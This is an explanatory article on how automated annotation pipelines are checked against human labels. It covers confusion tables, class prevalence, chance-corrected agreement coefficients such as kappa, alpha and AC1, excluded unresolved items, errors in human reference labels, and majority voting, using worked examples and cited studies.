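# How well automated annotation agrees with human labels, and what accuracy justifies using it for large training sets

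## What is compared when an automated pipeline is checked against human labels?

Automated annotation uses AI models, sometimes with rules or ordinary code, to label data that people would otherwise label by hand. A label may name the object in a photograph or record whether an answer is right. Developers mostly use the labelled data to train or test other models.

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 questions, each paired with a proposed answer, and wants to train a model only on the pairs whose answer is correct. The developer uses an automated annotation pipeline, which is the whole procedure that assigns labels without a person reading each item. The pipeline labels 900,000 pairs "correct" or "incorrect" and leaves the other 100,000 unresolved because its models give different labels or their confidence is too low.

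At a minute per pair, one person would need about eight working years to read the whole set. So people read a small part, and the case for trusting the rest depends on what they find. *Large-scale dataset of automatically classified rhetorical sections in scientific papers* (Verdi, Dalsgaard and Sinatra, 2026) describes a rule-based program that marked the introductions, methods and other sections in 15.6 million papers. People labeled 100 of those papers, two of which turned out not to be in English. With so few human labels, it matters a good deal what is compared, and "98% agreement with humans" can describe several different things.

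### The parts of a pipeline

A pipeline starts from written definitions of the labels. For the question-and-answer pairs, somebody has to decide whether to count an answer as correct if it was true in 2019 or if it gives the right number with the wrong unit. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), the three researchers and 13 language models labelled the same 100 political texts twice, the second time with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people, though two small ones did worse with the longer instructions.

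Next, one or more models label each item. For *E-Waste-Bench*, a set of 328,000 photographs of data-center hardware, Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used a single vision-language model to classify each image using definitions of 24 kinds of part. When the model could not classify an image, the pipeline used the category from the image's source.

Pipelines with several models need a rule for combining their outputs. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, extracted names, addresses and consulting hours from French medical directories of 1887–1906 with pairs of models from different companies, and accepted a field only when both models gave the same text. If two models err independently on 8.7% and 4.4% of fields, both will err on the same field less than 0.4% of the time. But Yi found a field where the errors were not independent. A hyphen at a line break in the surname "Taibout"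 looked like a faded letter, and both models read "Taitbout".

Yi sent items that failed the rule to a person who saw the page and both readings. In the finished dataset, these items made up 12.4% of fields for one pair of models and 14.4% for the other. Other pipelines pass such items to a stronger model or drop them. The last step is the human check. Yi had people verify 60 fields that the models had settled on their own, and the checkers found no errors. Lobandi and colleagues had eight annotators label a test set of nearly 10,000 images.

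### Three kinds of comparison

The reference label, against which the pipeline's label is checked, can come from one person, several people, or a procedure that determines the label without relying on anyone's opinion. Reports often use one term, "human agreement" or "accuracy", for all three.

**One annotator.** *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of each of two authors separately and averaged the results. Such an average reflects both the model's mistakes and each person's own errors and habits, so it means little without a measure of how often people agree with each other. In E-Waste-Bench, two annotators chose the same class for 74.0% of the 1,057 images they both saw. A single annotator, shown the same image again some 200 tasks later, repeated the earlier choice 84.0% of the time, so even a very good pipeline could not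 match that annotator on 98% of items.

Some pipelines are checked against **a majority or adjudicated label**, which combines several people's judgments. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, at least two people marked each of 300 answers and a third settled disagreements. The judge model, which decides whether an answer is correct, matched the final label on 92.67% of them. Pooling people's labels removes some individual noise, so a pipeline will usually score higher against a majority than against one person, even if its own labels stay the same. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, used 348 pairs of English sentences for which about 20 people had each picked the more natural sentence. One person agreed with the majority of the remaining judges on 86.9% of pairs, a panel of three on 91.9% and a panel of five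 on 93.4%.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lone human would not score 100% against the majority either, so a figure like 92.67% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do. One remedy is to score people the same way. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out each annotator in turn and tests whether the model or that annotator agrees more closely with the rest. *AltRA-Test* instead replaces one human label per item with the model's and checks whether agreement within the panel drops by more than a set margin. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the model passed in 71 of 201 pairings under the default prompt, and the task had the most influence on whether it passed. A model that passes can stand in for a typical annotator, but its labels may still be wrong.

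Some of the million questions are sums that can be checked with a calculator, and others ask for code that can be checked by running it. For these questions, the match rate is the pipeline's accuracy, and a mismatch is its mistake. Nakamura and colleagues note that without such a check, a mismatch could mean that the model is wrong, the person is wrong, or the text and the rules allow both readings.

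For medical tests, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the term "sensitivity" for comparisons with the best available method of establishing the truth. If the reference is anything weaker, the result of the same calculation is called "percent agreement", because two tests can agree and both be wrong. Annotation studies rarely make this distinction, even though human labels contain errors.

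It also matters whether the annotators saw the model's answers before giving their own. In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026), annotators saw a judge model's verdicts and had to say whether each was right. The model agreed with individual annotators on 95.8% of judgments, while the annotators agreed with each other on 93.7%. People tend to defer to a suggestion in front of them, so the 95.8% is probably somewhat higher than it would have been with blind labeling.

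### One table and the rates in it

Suppose people check 1,000 pairs drawn at random from the million and label them all correctly. The pipeline resolved 900 of these pairs and left 100 unresolved.

| | Truly correct | Truly incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline label "correct" | 792 | 10 | 802 |
| Pipeline label "incorrect" | 8 | 90 | 98 |
| **All resolved** | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Unresolved | 50 | 50 | 100 |
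| **All checked** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The first two rows and columns make up the usual two-by-two table. With "correct" as the class of interest, it gives these rates for the resolved pairs:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement (also accuracy, if the reference labels are right) | (792 + 90) / 900 | 98% |
| Sensitivity: share of correct pairs that the pipeline accepts | 792 / 800 | 99% |
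| False-positive rate: share of incorrect pairs that it accepts | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Precision: share of accepted pairs that are correct | 792 / 802 | 98.8% |
| Prevalence: share of pairs that are correct | 800 / 900 | 88.9% |

So a pipeline with 98% agreement lets through one in ten of the incorrect pairs. Its agreement is high mostly because correct pairs outnumber incorrect ones eight to one. In a starker case from Tang and Qu, three models were each asked to pick the better sentence in a pair, and they agreed with the human majority on 94–95% of the English pairs. A program that approved every pair without reading it would have done about as well, because in only 19 of the 348 pairs did half or fewer of the people choose the sentence that the benchmark's makers intended. The models caught only 9–20% of those 19 pairs, while a single person caught 47%, though estimates from so few pairs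 are rough.

A match in prevalence is even weaker evidence. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a model whose estimate of the share of hateful tweets in a collection matched the true figure, 43.0%. The model had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones, and the two errors cancelled out. At those error rates, only about 73% of its individual labels were correct.

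The class has to be named too. With "incorrect" as the class of interest, the sensitivity in the example is 90% (90 of 100) rather than 99%. *DKL* (2026) reports such a figure for a task similar to the running example. A model rated question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10, and the pipeline dropped everything below 10. That removed about 71% of the ill-formed pairs that people had identified, and cut the larger of two datasets from 2,269 pairs to 1,554. The 71% does not measure how many of the 715 discarded pairs were sound.

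The type of error that does more harm depends on how the labels are used. When people checked 57 verdicts from the answer evaluator used in *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026), they found that it mostly erred by rejecting valid items. For a training set, this is less harmful than accepting invalid ones, because it shrinks the set without adding wrong answers.

### The row that usually goes missing

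Most published tables cover only the resolved items. In the example, this leaves out 50 of the 150 incorrect pairs. Across all 1,000 pairs that people checked, the pipeline gave the right label to 882, or 88.2%.

Medical studies also often leave out inconclusive results. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) cites a finding that 40% of studies of one heart scan excluded missing and inconclusive results from the analysis. Excluding them tends to overstate accuracy, because the clear cases remain. The FDA suggests computing the rates twice, once with the inconclusive results counted as positive and once as negative. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends reporting them in a separate row and counting every one as an error. By that count, the pipeline's sensitivity falls to 93.2% (792 of 850) and its false-positive rate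 rises to 40% (60 of 150). This is deliberately pessimistic, because the pipeline gave no answer for those pairs rather than a wrong one, but readers who see the separate row can count them differently.

Researchers can also remove items before they tabulate the results. Yi discarded 150 of 210 columns of directory text, partly on the basis of low agreement between the models, and agreement between one pair of models rose from 79.7% to 87.6%. Yi acknowledges that this selection may favour easier columns.

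In E-Waste-Bench, whether the model agrees with annotators more than they agree with each other depends on which images are included. On images that annotators assigned to one of the 24 classes, the model that produced the training labels matched them 77.9% of the time, slightly above the 76.8% agreement between annotators. When the test also includes images that show none of the 24 parts, about a fifth of the total, the model's agreement drops to 66.2% and the annotators' to 74.0%.

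### From benchmark items to the training corpus

It is cheapest to test a pipeline on a benchmark, a public set of items that already have human labels, because nobody has to hire annotators. The results can also be compared with other people's. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes the common practice of collecting expert ratings on a convenient sample of benchmark items, checking whether agreement clears some threshold, and then using the model alone if it does.

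Class balance by itself can undo the result. Suppose that the 900 resolved pairs in the table came from a benchmark, and that in the real corpus half of the answers are wrong. Let the pipeline treat each kind of pair exactly as before, with 99% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. Out of 1,000 pairs it now accepts 495 correct and 50 incorrect ones. Agreement slips from 98% to 94.5%, while the share of wrong answers among the accepted pairs climbs from 1.2% to 9.2%. In general, with prevalence p, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f,

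precision = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

and a change in p moves the result even when s and f stay fixed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes the same point about judge models: what a verdict implies about the true label depends on the mix of items, so an estimate from one mix is unsafe for another.

Usually s and f also change, because topics and difficulty change along with the balance. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which chance-corrected agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the same general task. An image classifier that Lobandi and colleagues trained on their machine-made labels was right on 84.7% of product-catalog photographs but on only 42.1% of those from marketplaces and auctions, which were the closest images in the test set to hardware leaving service. Testing only on catalog photographs would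 have shown about twice the accuracy that a recycler might see.

A test set can also be harder than the training data. Lobandi and colleagues deliberately took up to a quarter of each class in their test set from images on which the labelling models disagreed with each other or with the source, so their figures probably understate the quality of the training labels. The FDA advises studying medical tests on the people for whom they are intended, including difficult cases. Following the same principle, the developer with a million pairs would have people label some of those pairs, whatever the benchmark score was.

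## Which agreement statistic should be reported, and what does each one hide?

After people label a sample of the developer's own pairs, most reports reduce the resulting table to a single number. The simplest is percent agreement, the share of items that the pipeline and the person label the same way. In the running example, it is 98% for the resolved pairs.

Percentages like this are hard to compare between studies because annotators also agree by chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that the amount of chance agreement depends on the number of labels and how evenly they occur. People who choose at random between two labels agree half the time, but with three labels they agree only a third of the time. If 95% of items are of one kind and two annotators assign labels blindly in that proportion, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05²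 = 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than blind labelling.

### Kappa, alpha and AC1

Most corrections for luck have the form

coefficient = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

where Ao is the observed agreement and Ae the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. What differs between coefficients is the estimate of Ae, and behind it the idea of what an annotator does when labelling by chance.

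Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, assumes that each annotator labels at random but keeps to their own usual mix of labels. If the pipeline labels a share p₁ of the pairs "correct" and people label a share p₂ "correct", then

Ae = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

In the example, p₁ is 802/900 and p₂ is 800/900, so Ae is 0.804. Assigning labels at random at these rates would produce about 80% agreement, and kappa is (0.980 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.90.

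Scott's pi, an older coefficient, instead estimates chance agreement from both annotators' pooled labels. Fleiss extended it to more than two annotators in 1971, so the "Fleiss' kappa" in many papers is a form of pi, as Artstein and Poesio point out. Kappa and pi differ only when annotators use the labels at different rates, for instance because the pipeline is more lenient than the people. Kappa is then a little higher, because its formula counts part of that difference as chance. Artstein and Poesio prefer pi for judging whether a labelling procedure is reproducible, though they say the gap is usually small.

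Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Here Do is the average distance between two labels given to the same item, and De is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. With plain categories, the distance is 0 for identical labels and 1 for different ones, and alpha is then almost the same as pi. In the running example, alpha is also 0.90.

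The distance can also reflect that some disagreements are worse than others. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two annotators disagree on 12 of 100 utterances. Counting six of these as half-disagreements, because the two labels are close in meaning, raises the coefficient from 0.80 to 0.82. A developer could do the same with "correct", "partly correct" and "incorrect". But different distances give different alphas for the same labels, so a report has to state which distance it used.

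Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, starts from a different picture, in which annotators know the right label for most items and guess on the rest. A guess lands on either of two labels half the time, so half of the items that involve a guess end in agreement by luck. Nobody can observe how often annotators guess, so Gwet estimates it as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items labelled "correct". This is 1 when the two labels are equally common and close to 0 when nearly every item gets the same one. Half of it gives the chance term of Gwet's coefficient, AC1:

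Ae = 2p(1 − p)

In the example, p is 0.89, Ae is 0.196 and AC1 is 0.975, well above kappa's 0.90. For two labels, AC1's chance term is exactly 1 minus pi's. Both terms are 0.5 when the labels are equally common, and as one label becomes more frequent, pi's term rises towards 1 while AC1's falls towards 0.

The choice of statistic hardly matters on balanced data. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, applies the formulas to 100 items on which two raters agree 75 times and use both labels about equally. Kappa is 0.51, and pi and AC1 are both 0.50.

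| | Idea of chance | More than two annotators | Missing labels | Ordered labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | None | Average over pairs of annotators | Skips items with one label | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator's own mix of labels | Only in an extended version | Not in the basic form | Weighted kappa |
| Krippendorff's alpha | The pooled mix of labels | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the distance |
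| Gwet's AC1 | Guesses on some items | Yes | Yes | A variant, AC2 |

The AC1 entries come from *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) and, for missing labels, *Similarity corpus on microbial transcriptional regulation*.

The columns on annotators and missing labels need care when one of the annotators is a pipeline. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* argues that these coefficients describe agreement within a group, while the developer wants to know how the model compares with the group. With three people and one pipeline, only three of the six pairs include the pipeline. If the people agree with each other on 95% of items and the pipeline agrees with each of them on 80%, the average is 87.5%, which overstates the pipeline's agreement with people. It is better to compute that agreement separately.

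Alpha handles missing labels by excluding every item with fewer than two labels. When one pipeline is compared with one person, this removes all 100 unresolved pairs, so the 0.90 describes only the resolved ones. If the developer instead counts "unresolved" as a third label that people never use, agreement is 88.2% and kappa falls to 0.61.

### When nearly all items belong to one class

Suppose that 98% of the pairs are correct and the pipeline labels every pair "correct" without reading it. It agrees with people 98% of the time. For kappa, p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0.98, so

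Ae = 1 × 0.98 + 0 × 0.02 = 0.98

and kappa is (0.98 − 0.98) / (1 − 0.98) = 0. The table sets this pipeline beside two others that also reach 98%.

| Per 1,000 pairs | Always "correct" | Catches half of the incorrect pairs | Half of all pairs are incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both label it "correct" | 980 | 970 | 490 |
| Only the pipeline labels it "correct" | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Only people label it "correct" | 0 | 10 | 10 |
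| Both label it "incorrect" | 0 | 10 | 490 |
| **Percent agreement** | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| **Kappa** | 0 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| **AC1** | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Percent agreement is the same for all three. AC1 barely distinguishes the pipeline that catches no wrong answers from the one that catches half of them, and scores the first slightly higher (0.9796 against 0.9792). Kappa separates them clearly because, as Artstein and Poesio show, when one label is rare and both annotators use it equally often, kappa is roughly the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other also gave. In the middle column that share is 10 out of 20.

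A real case is the validation in Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They had a language model annotate records of AI agents working on scientific problems. The model labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, judgments and so on, and drew links between related steps. Three experts then reviewed its annotations for a sample of 25 records. For the step labels, the row comparing reviewers R2 and R3 has four entries:

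| Column | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | −0.006 | Agreement corrected for each reviewer's mix of verdicts |
| PABAK | 0.976 | "Prevalence- and bias-adjusted" kappa |
| % Agree | 98.8% | Percent agreement |
| n | 415 | Annotations that both reviewed |

The labels in this comparison appear to be the reviewers' verdicts on the model's annotations, because the paper describes them as heavily skewed toward "correct". The numbers are consistent with five disagreements, where one reviewer rejected two annotations and the other rejected three different ones. With so few rejections, a single annotation can change kappa a lot. If the reviewers had shared just one of these rejections, agreement would have been 99.3% and kappa 0.40.

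Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that the skew lowers kappa and offer PABAK as the more informative figure. But PABAK sets the chance term to one half regardless of the data. With two labels it equals twice the percent agreement minus 1, so the 0.976 is the 98.8% on another scale. The pipeline that always answers "correct" would have a PABAK of 0.96. Kappa does add information here. Reviewers R1 and R3 agreed less often, on 94.5% of step labels, but their kappa was higher, at 0.197, because their rejections overlapped more than chance would predict.

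The paper also reports that the experts agreed with the model on 95.7% of annotations and with each other on 92.6%, and concludes that the pipeline performs within the range of human experts. If "agreeing with the model" means accepting its annotation, as the figures suggest, agreement with the model is almost guaranteed to be higher than agreement between the experts. When two reviewers reject different items, both sets of rejections count as disagreements between them. R1 accepted 92.8% of the step labels and R2 accepted 99.3%, so if they rejected different items, they would agree on 100 − 7.2 − 0.7 = 92.1%, which is exactly the agreement reported for them. The high acceptance rates are still some evidence that the annotations were reasonable, but comparing them with human-human agreement adds little. If the experts had labelled the steps without seeing the model's choices, the items would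 have been spread over several types, and kappa would have tested whether people and the model can tell those types apart.

### Is kappa at fault, or the sample?

Gwet blames pi's formula when pi is low despite high agreement. In one example, two raters classify 125 people. They agree that 118 have a trait and disagree about the other seven. Agreement is 94.4%, but pi is −0.03, which seems absurd for raters who nearly always agree. Gwet's alternative statistic, AC1, is 0.94 for the same data.

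Gwet also shows that kappa can change with the sample even when the raters' skill does not. Suppose two annotators each label 95% of the items in both classes correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of items regardless of the class balance. By Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.81 when the rarer class makes up 50% of the items, 0.61 when it makes up 10%, and 0.25 when it makes up 2%. Gwet attributes the problem to kappa's term for chance agreement, which treats every label as if it might be random. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* adds that this term is a true probability of agreement only if the two sets of labels are independent, which is never the case for two competent annotators.

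Artstein and Poesio think the low values are justified, because reliable annotators have to be able to tell the categories apart. When one category is very common, annotators can also reach high agreement by labelling everything the same way, so the real test is whether they agree on the rare items. If the sample contains almost none, as in Gwet's example, that agreement has not been tested, and a coefficient near zero describes the data fairly.

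For filtering training data, Artstein and Poesio have the better argument. The pipeline's purpose is to find wrong answers, so a coefficient that scores it 0.98 when it finds none is a poor safeguard. AC1's assumptions also fit people better than models. AC1 assumes that every label is either right or a coin toss, but a model that defaults to "correct" whenever it is unsure is not choosing at random. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's chance term cannot exceed 0.5 even if some annotators label completely at random.

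Gwet is still right that two kappas from samples with different mixes of labels are not comparable. A fall from 0.81 to 0.25 may have nothing to do with the annotators. Replacing kappa with another coefficient does not help when the sample has too few rare items. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's rule of thumb that each category should be common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. Two annotators who each use a label for 2% of items would both give it to the same item by chance 0.04% of the time, so a random sample would need 12,500 items. In the running example, 11% of the resolved pairs are incorrect, so about 410 pairs are enough.

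### Words for numbers

Many reports translate the coefficient into a word. The most popular scale is from Landis and Koch (1977):

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline. They did not derive the bands from the consequences of error in any particular use. On this scale, the two annotators who are right 95% of the time have "almost perfect" agreement on a balanced sample and "fair" agreement on one where 2% of the items are in the rarer class.

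The word used to describe a level of agreement also depends on the coefficient. Ríos-García and colleagues call their reviewers' agreement "substantial" based on a mean PABAK of 0.853, which would be "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. The mean kappa from the same verdicts is 0.067, which is "slight" on that scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the scale to AC1 for the same reason.

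Researchers who study texts have mostly followed stricter cut-offs. In 1980 Krippendorff suggested 0.8 for good reliability and said values between 0.67 and 0.8 allowed only tentative conclusions. He later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". According to a textbook that compared several such proposals, 0.90 would satisfy everyone. Artstein and Poesio described the choice of a threshold as "little more than a black art" after reviewing a decade of practice in their field.

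None of these cut-offs was meant to show whether labels are good enough to train a model. Artstein and Poesio cite simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which agreement coefficients were poor predictors of how well a model would learn from the labels. Models could learn from very noisy labels if the disagreements had no pattern, but they had trouble when annotators agreed closely and their few disagreements did have a pattern, because the models learned that pattern too. A coefficient of 0.85 could describe either dataset because it doesn't show whether the disagreements have a pattern.

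### Matching totals

Some validations do not compare automated and human labels item by item. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 56,931 sentences from the reasoning AI models wrote when given harmful requests. Each sentence has one of 16 labels for its role, such as overriding a refusal or noting a risk. Eight people in two groups labelled 691 sentences from 13 pieces of reasoning, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the whole set, using some of the human-labelled sentences as examples.

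As evidence for the quality of the machine labels, Kakkar and colleagues report that each label has a similar share in the full set and the human-labelled subset. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is 0.035 bits, on a scale from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no label in common. They take this to indicate "strong annotation consistency".

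The divergence depends only on the label totals. Randomly shuffling the machine labels among the sentences would leave it at 0.035 bits, although only about 21% of the sentences would keep the same label. The model that estimated the share of hateful tweets correctly while getting about a quarter of them wrong is a milder example of the same problem. With 16 labels, errors can cancel out in many more ways.

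The comparison could also make the pipeline look worse than it is. The human totals come from 13 pieces of reasoning and the machine totals from 1,018, so even a perfect pipeline would show some divergence if the 13 were unusual. A divergence of 0.035 bits is also larger than it looks, since with two labels it is the divergence between a 50–50 split and a split of roughly 71–29.

The same paper also gives a rough idea of how much item-level labels can vary on this task. When Kakkar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the label definitions and some examples, it matched the dataset's model-generated labels on 69.6% of about 54,000 sentences. This does not show which model was right on the other 30%, and some of those sentences probably allow more than one label. But two models that disagree this often cannot both match people closely.

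Labelling the full dataset cost $22.38. At that rate, running the model on the 691 sentences that already have human labels would have cost about 27 cents. After setting aside the sentences used as examples, Kakkar and colleagues could have cross-tabulated the model's labels with the human ones to show directly which of the 16 labels the model confuses.

### What to report

For the million question-and-answer pairs, a minimum report based on the 1,000 checked pairs would contain the following.

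| What to report | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Full confusion table | 792, 10, 8 and 90 resolved pairs, plus 50 correct and 50 incorrect pairs left unresolved |
| Rates for each class | Accepts 99% of correct pairs and rejects 90% of incorrect ones, among resolved pairs |
| One chance-corrected coefficient, by name | Cohen's kappa of 0.90 on resolved pairs |
| Coverage | 90% overall: 94% of correct pairs and 67% of incorrect ones |
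| 95% intervals | 97–99% for agreement, 83–94% for the share of incorrect pairs rejected, 0.85–0.94 for kappa |

The confusion table matters most because readers can calculate every other figure from it, including whichever coefficient they prefer. With 16 labels, the table is a 16-by-16 grid, which still fits in an appendix. Coverage for each class is worth adding because the overall figure can hide gaps concentrated in certain classes, as it does here.

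Kappa is enough for one pipeline and one set of reference labels. Alpha is better when several people label overlapping parts of the sample or the labels have an order. A developer who prefers AC1 should also report kappa, since a large gap between the two suggests that one class dominates the sample. Intervals are more useful than a test of whether agreement beats chance, which Cohen called trivial in 1960 because people usually expect agreement far above chance. Intervals also show which estimates are less precise. The interval for the incorrect pairs is about six times as wide as the one for overall agreement, because it is based on 100 pairs instead of 900 and on a rate further from 100%.

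## Are the human labels good enough to serve as the standard?

The rates given so far for the running example assume that people labelled all 1,000 checked pairs correctly. But people misread questions, lose concentration and sometimes believe things that are false. When a person labels a pair incorrectly, a plain agreement figure counts the pipeline as wrong unless it made the same mistake.

### What human errors do to the score

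Suppose the pipeline is wrong on a share m of the pairs and the person on a share h, and the two make their errors independently. With only two labels, they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − m)(1 − h) + mh

If the pipeline's error rate m is 2% and the human labels' error rate h is 5%, and the errors are independent, agreement is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93.2%. Even a perfect pipeline would agree with these labels only 95% of the time, so no pipeline with independent errors can reach 98%.

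Human labeling errors distort measured agreement most for the rarer class. If people mislabel 5% of the correct pairs and 5% of the incorrect ones, they will mark about 135 of the 900 resolved pairs as "incorrect". These include 95 of the 100 that really are incorrect and 40 of the 800 that are correct. The pipeline rejects about 86 of these 135, so it appears to catch 64% of the incorrect pairs instead of 90%. Kappa drops from 0.90 to 0.70, although the pipeline's labels haven't changed.

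A developer can estimate h by having two people label the same pairs separately. If they are equally accurate and err independently, they will agree on (1 − h)² + h² of the pairs, which is 90.5% when h is 5%. The pipeline's own error rate then follows from

m = (1 − h − agreement) / (1 − 2h)

and comes out at (0.95 − 0.932) / 0.90 = 2%. This correction is fragile, however. With 900 pairs, the 93.2% has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts m anywhere from 0.2% to 3.8% even if h is known exactly. Better reference labels are usually worth more than a cleverer correction.

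### When both make the same mistake

Errors are often not independent, because a confusing question confuses models and people alike. If both are wrong on a share s of the pairs,

agreement = 1 − m − h + 2s

Suppose the human labels are wrong on 5% of pairs, and the pipeline repeats all of those errors and adds errors on another 2%. Agreement is then 1 − 0.07 − 0.05 + 0.10 = 98%. The pipeline is wrong on 7% of pairs, yet it scores three points higher than a perfect pipeline, which would score 95%.

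Without any assumption about s, an agreement figure only limits how far apart the two error rates can be. At 98% agreement, m and h differ by at most two percentage points. If 5% of the human labels are wrong, the pipeline's error rate is between 3% and 7%.

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, re-examined a standard document-classification benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, memos and invoices. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong, yet the best published model matches 98.8% of the labels in the test set. In about half of the errors, the page fitted no category, and in some others it fitted several. A different category was clearly correct for 3.84% of pages. If the test set is typical, the model must give the same wrong label as the benchmark on at least two-thirds of those pages.

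Models can learn such errors because the errors have a pattern. Memos made up 84% of the "letters" that Larson and Leach moved to another category. The collection's placeholder pages for images not available online are usually labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified all 54 placeholders in the test set as advertisements, including 11 that had other labels.

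A language model that has never seen the reference labels can still make the same errors as the people who wrote them, for instance when a misconception is common in its training text. Those people may also have used a language model themselves, in which case the measured agreement with people is partly agreement between models. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) cites an estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers use one.

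### How many human labels are wrong?

Most dataset papers give no error rate. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, read 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of those with human annotation, 18% reported an error rate, and the reported rates had a mean of 8.27% and a median of 6.00%. Klie and colleagues expect their sample to make the field look better than it is, since it came from leading conferences and leaned towards popular datasets.

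Ten papers report human checks of automatically labelled datasets. The mean error rate was 8.93%, close to the figure for human labels. Most of these datasets predate today's language models.

Reported error rates can also be far too low. TACRED is a dataset of sentences labelled with the relation between two named things. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong, but another group later inspected the whole dataset and found that 23.9% were. The two groups probably judged the labels by different standards. Chance explains little of the gap, because a sample of 300 has a margin of error of only about three percentage points here, though Klie and colleagues present the case as a warning about small samples.

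Larson and Leach saw a milder version of the same effect. An earlier check of 16,000 training pages had found 8.1% wrong, while the full review found 9.0% by the same definition, a gap about twice the sampling error. One possible reason is that some inconsistencies are visible only to someone who reads a whole category. Press releases, for example, appeared under both "news article" and "presentation".

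Their own figure may also be too low. Seven student volunteers marked each page's label "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the project lead re-read every "no" and "unsure" but only a sample of the "yes" verdicts. This process catches correct labels that the volunteers rejected more reliably than wrong labels that they accepted.

Other recent re-checks give a wide range:

- *LongBanana* (2026), a benchmark for image generation, has 46,700 expert judgments. In the part that two experts labelled, 9.2% of judgments needed adjudication, and a random audit still led to corrections in 3.34%.
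- For *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), researchers re-examined 100 annotations about research papers that had already passed a human quality check. They judged 26% to be wrong. They used a model's output in the process, which may have influenced their verdicts.
- *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) re-checks 200 labels in each of four well-known image datasets and shows some very clear errors, such as buses labelled as trucks. The reviewers did not always agree either. In one comparison, individual ratings on a three-step scale matched the reviewers' average in 83% of cases.

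Researchers can measure a checker's own error rate by mixing in items with known answers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) uses this method on two collections of images that models tend to get wrong. One volunteer judged 400 labels from these collections, plus 30 control images whose true labels were known. The volunteer never rejected a correct control label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. If a checker who catches only 71% of wrong labels reports that 30% of labels are wrong, the corrected figure is 0.30 / 0.71 = 42%. The 29% is very rough because the controls included only 15 wrong labels.

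An h of 5% is therefore realistic for careful annotation but too low for much of the annotation in use. A pipeline that is right 98% of the time will often be more accurate than the labels used to check it.

### Settling disagreements

The usual remedy is to collect several people's labels for each item and reconcile them. In Klie and colleagues' survey, 34% of the labelling datasets used a majority vote, 14% had a skilled person decide, and 46% did not make the method clear. Only two papers used the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates how often each annotator confuses each pair of labels and gives more weight to reliable annotators.

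Majority voting corrects most random mistakes. If three people are each wrong on 5% of pairs independently, at least two of them will be wrong on only 0.7%. But if all three share a misconception, the majority label will be wrong too. The same limit applies to panels of models. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.36, which makes the panel equivalent to about 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) = 2.6 independent votes.

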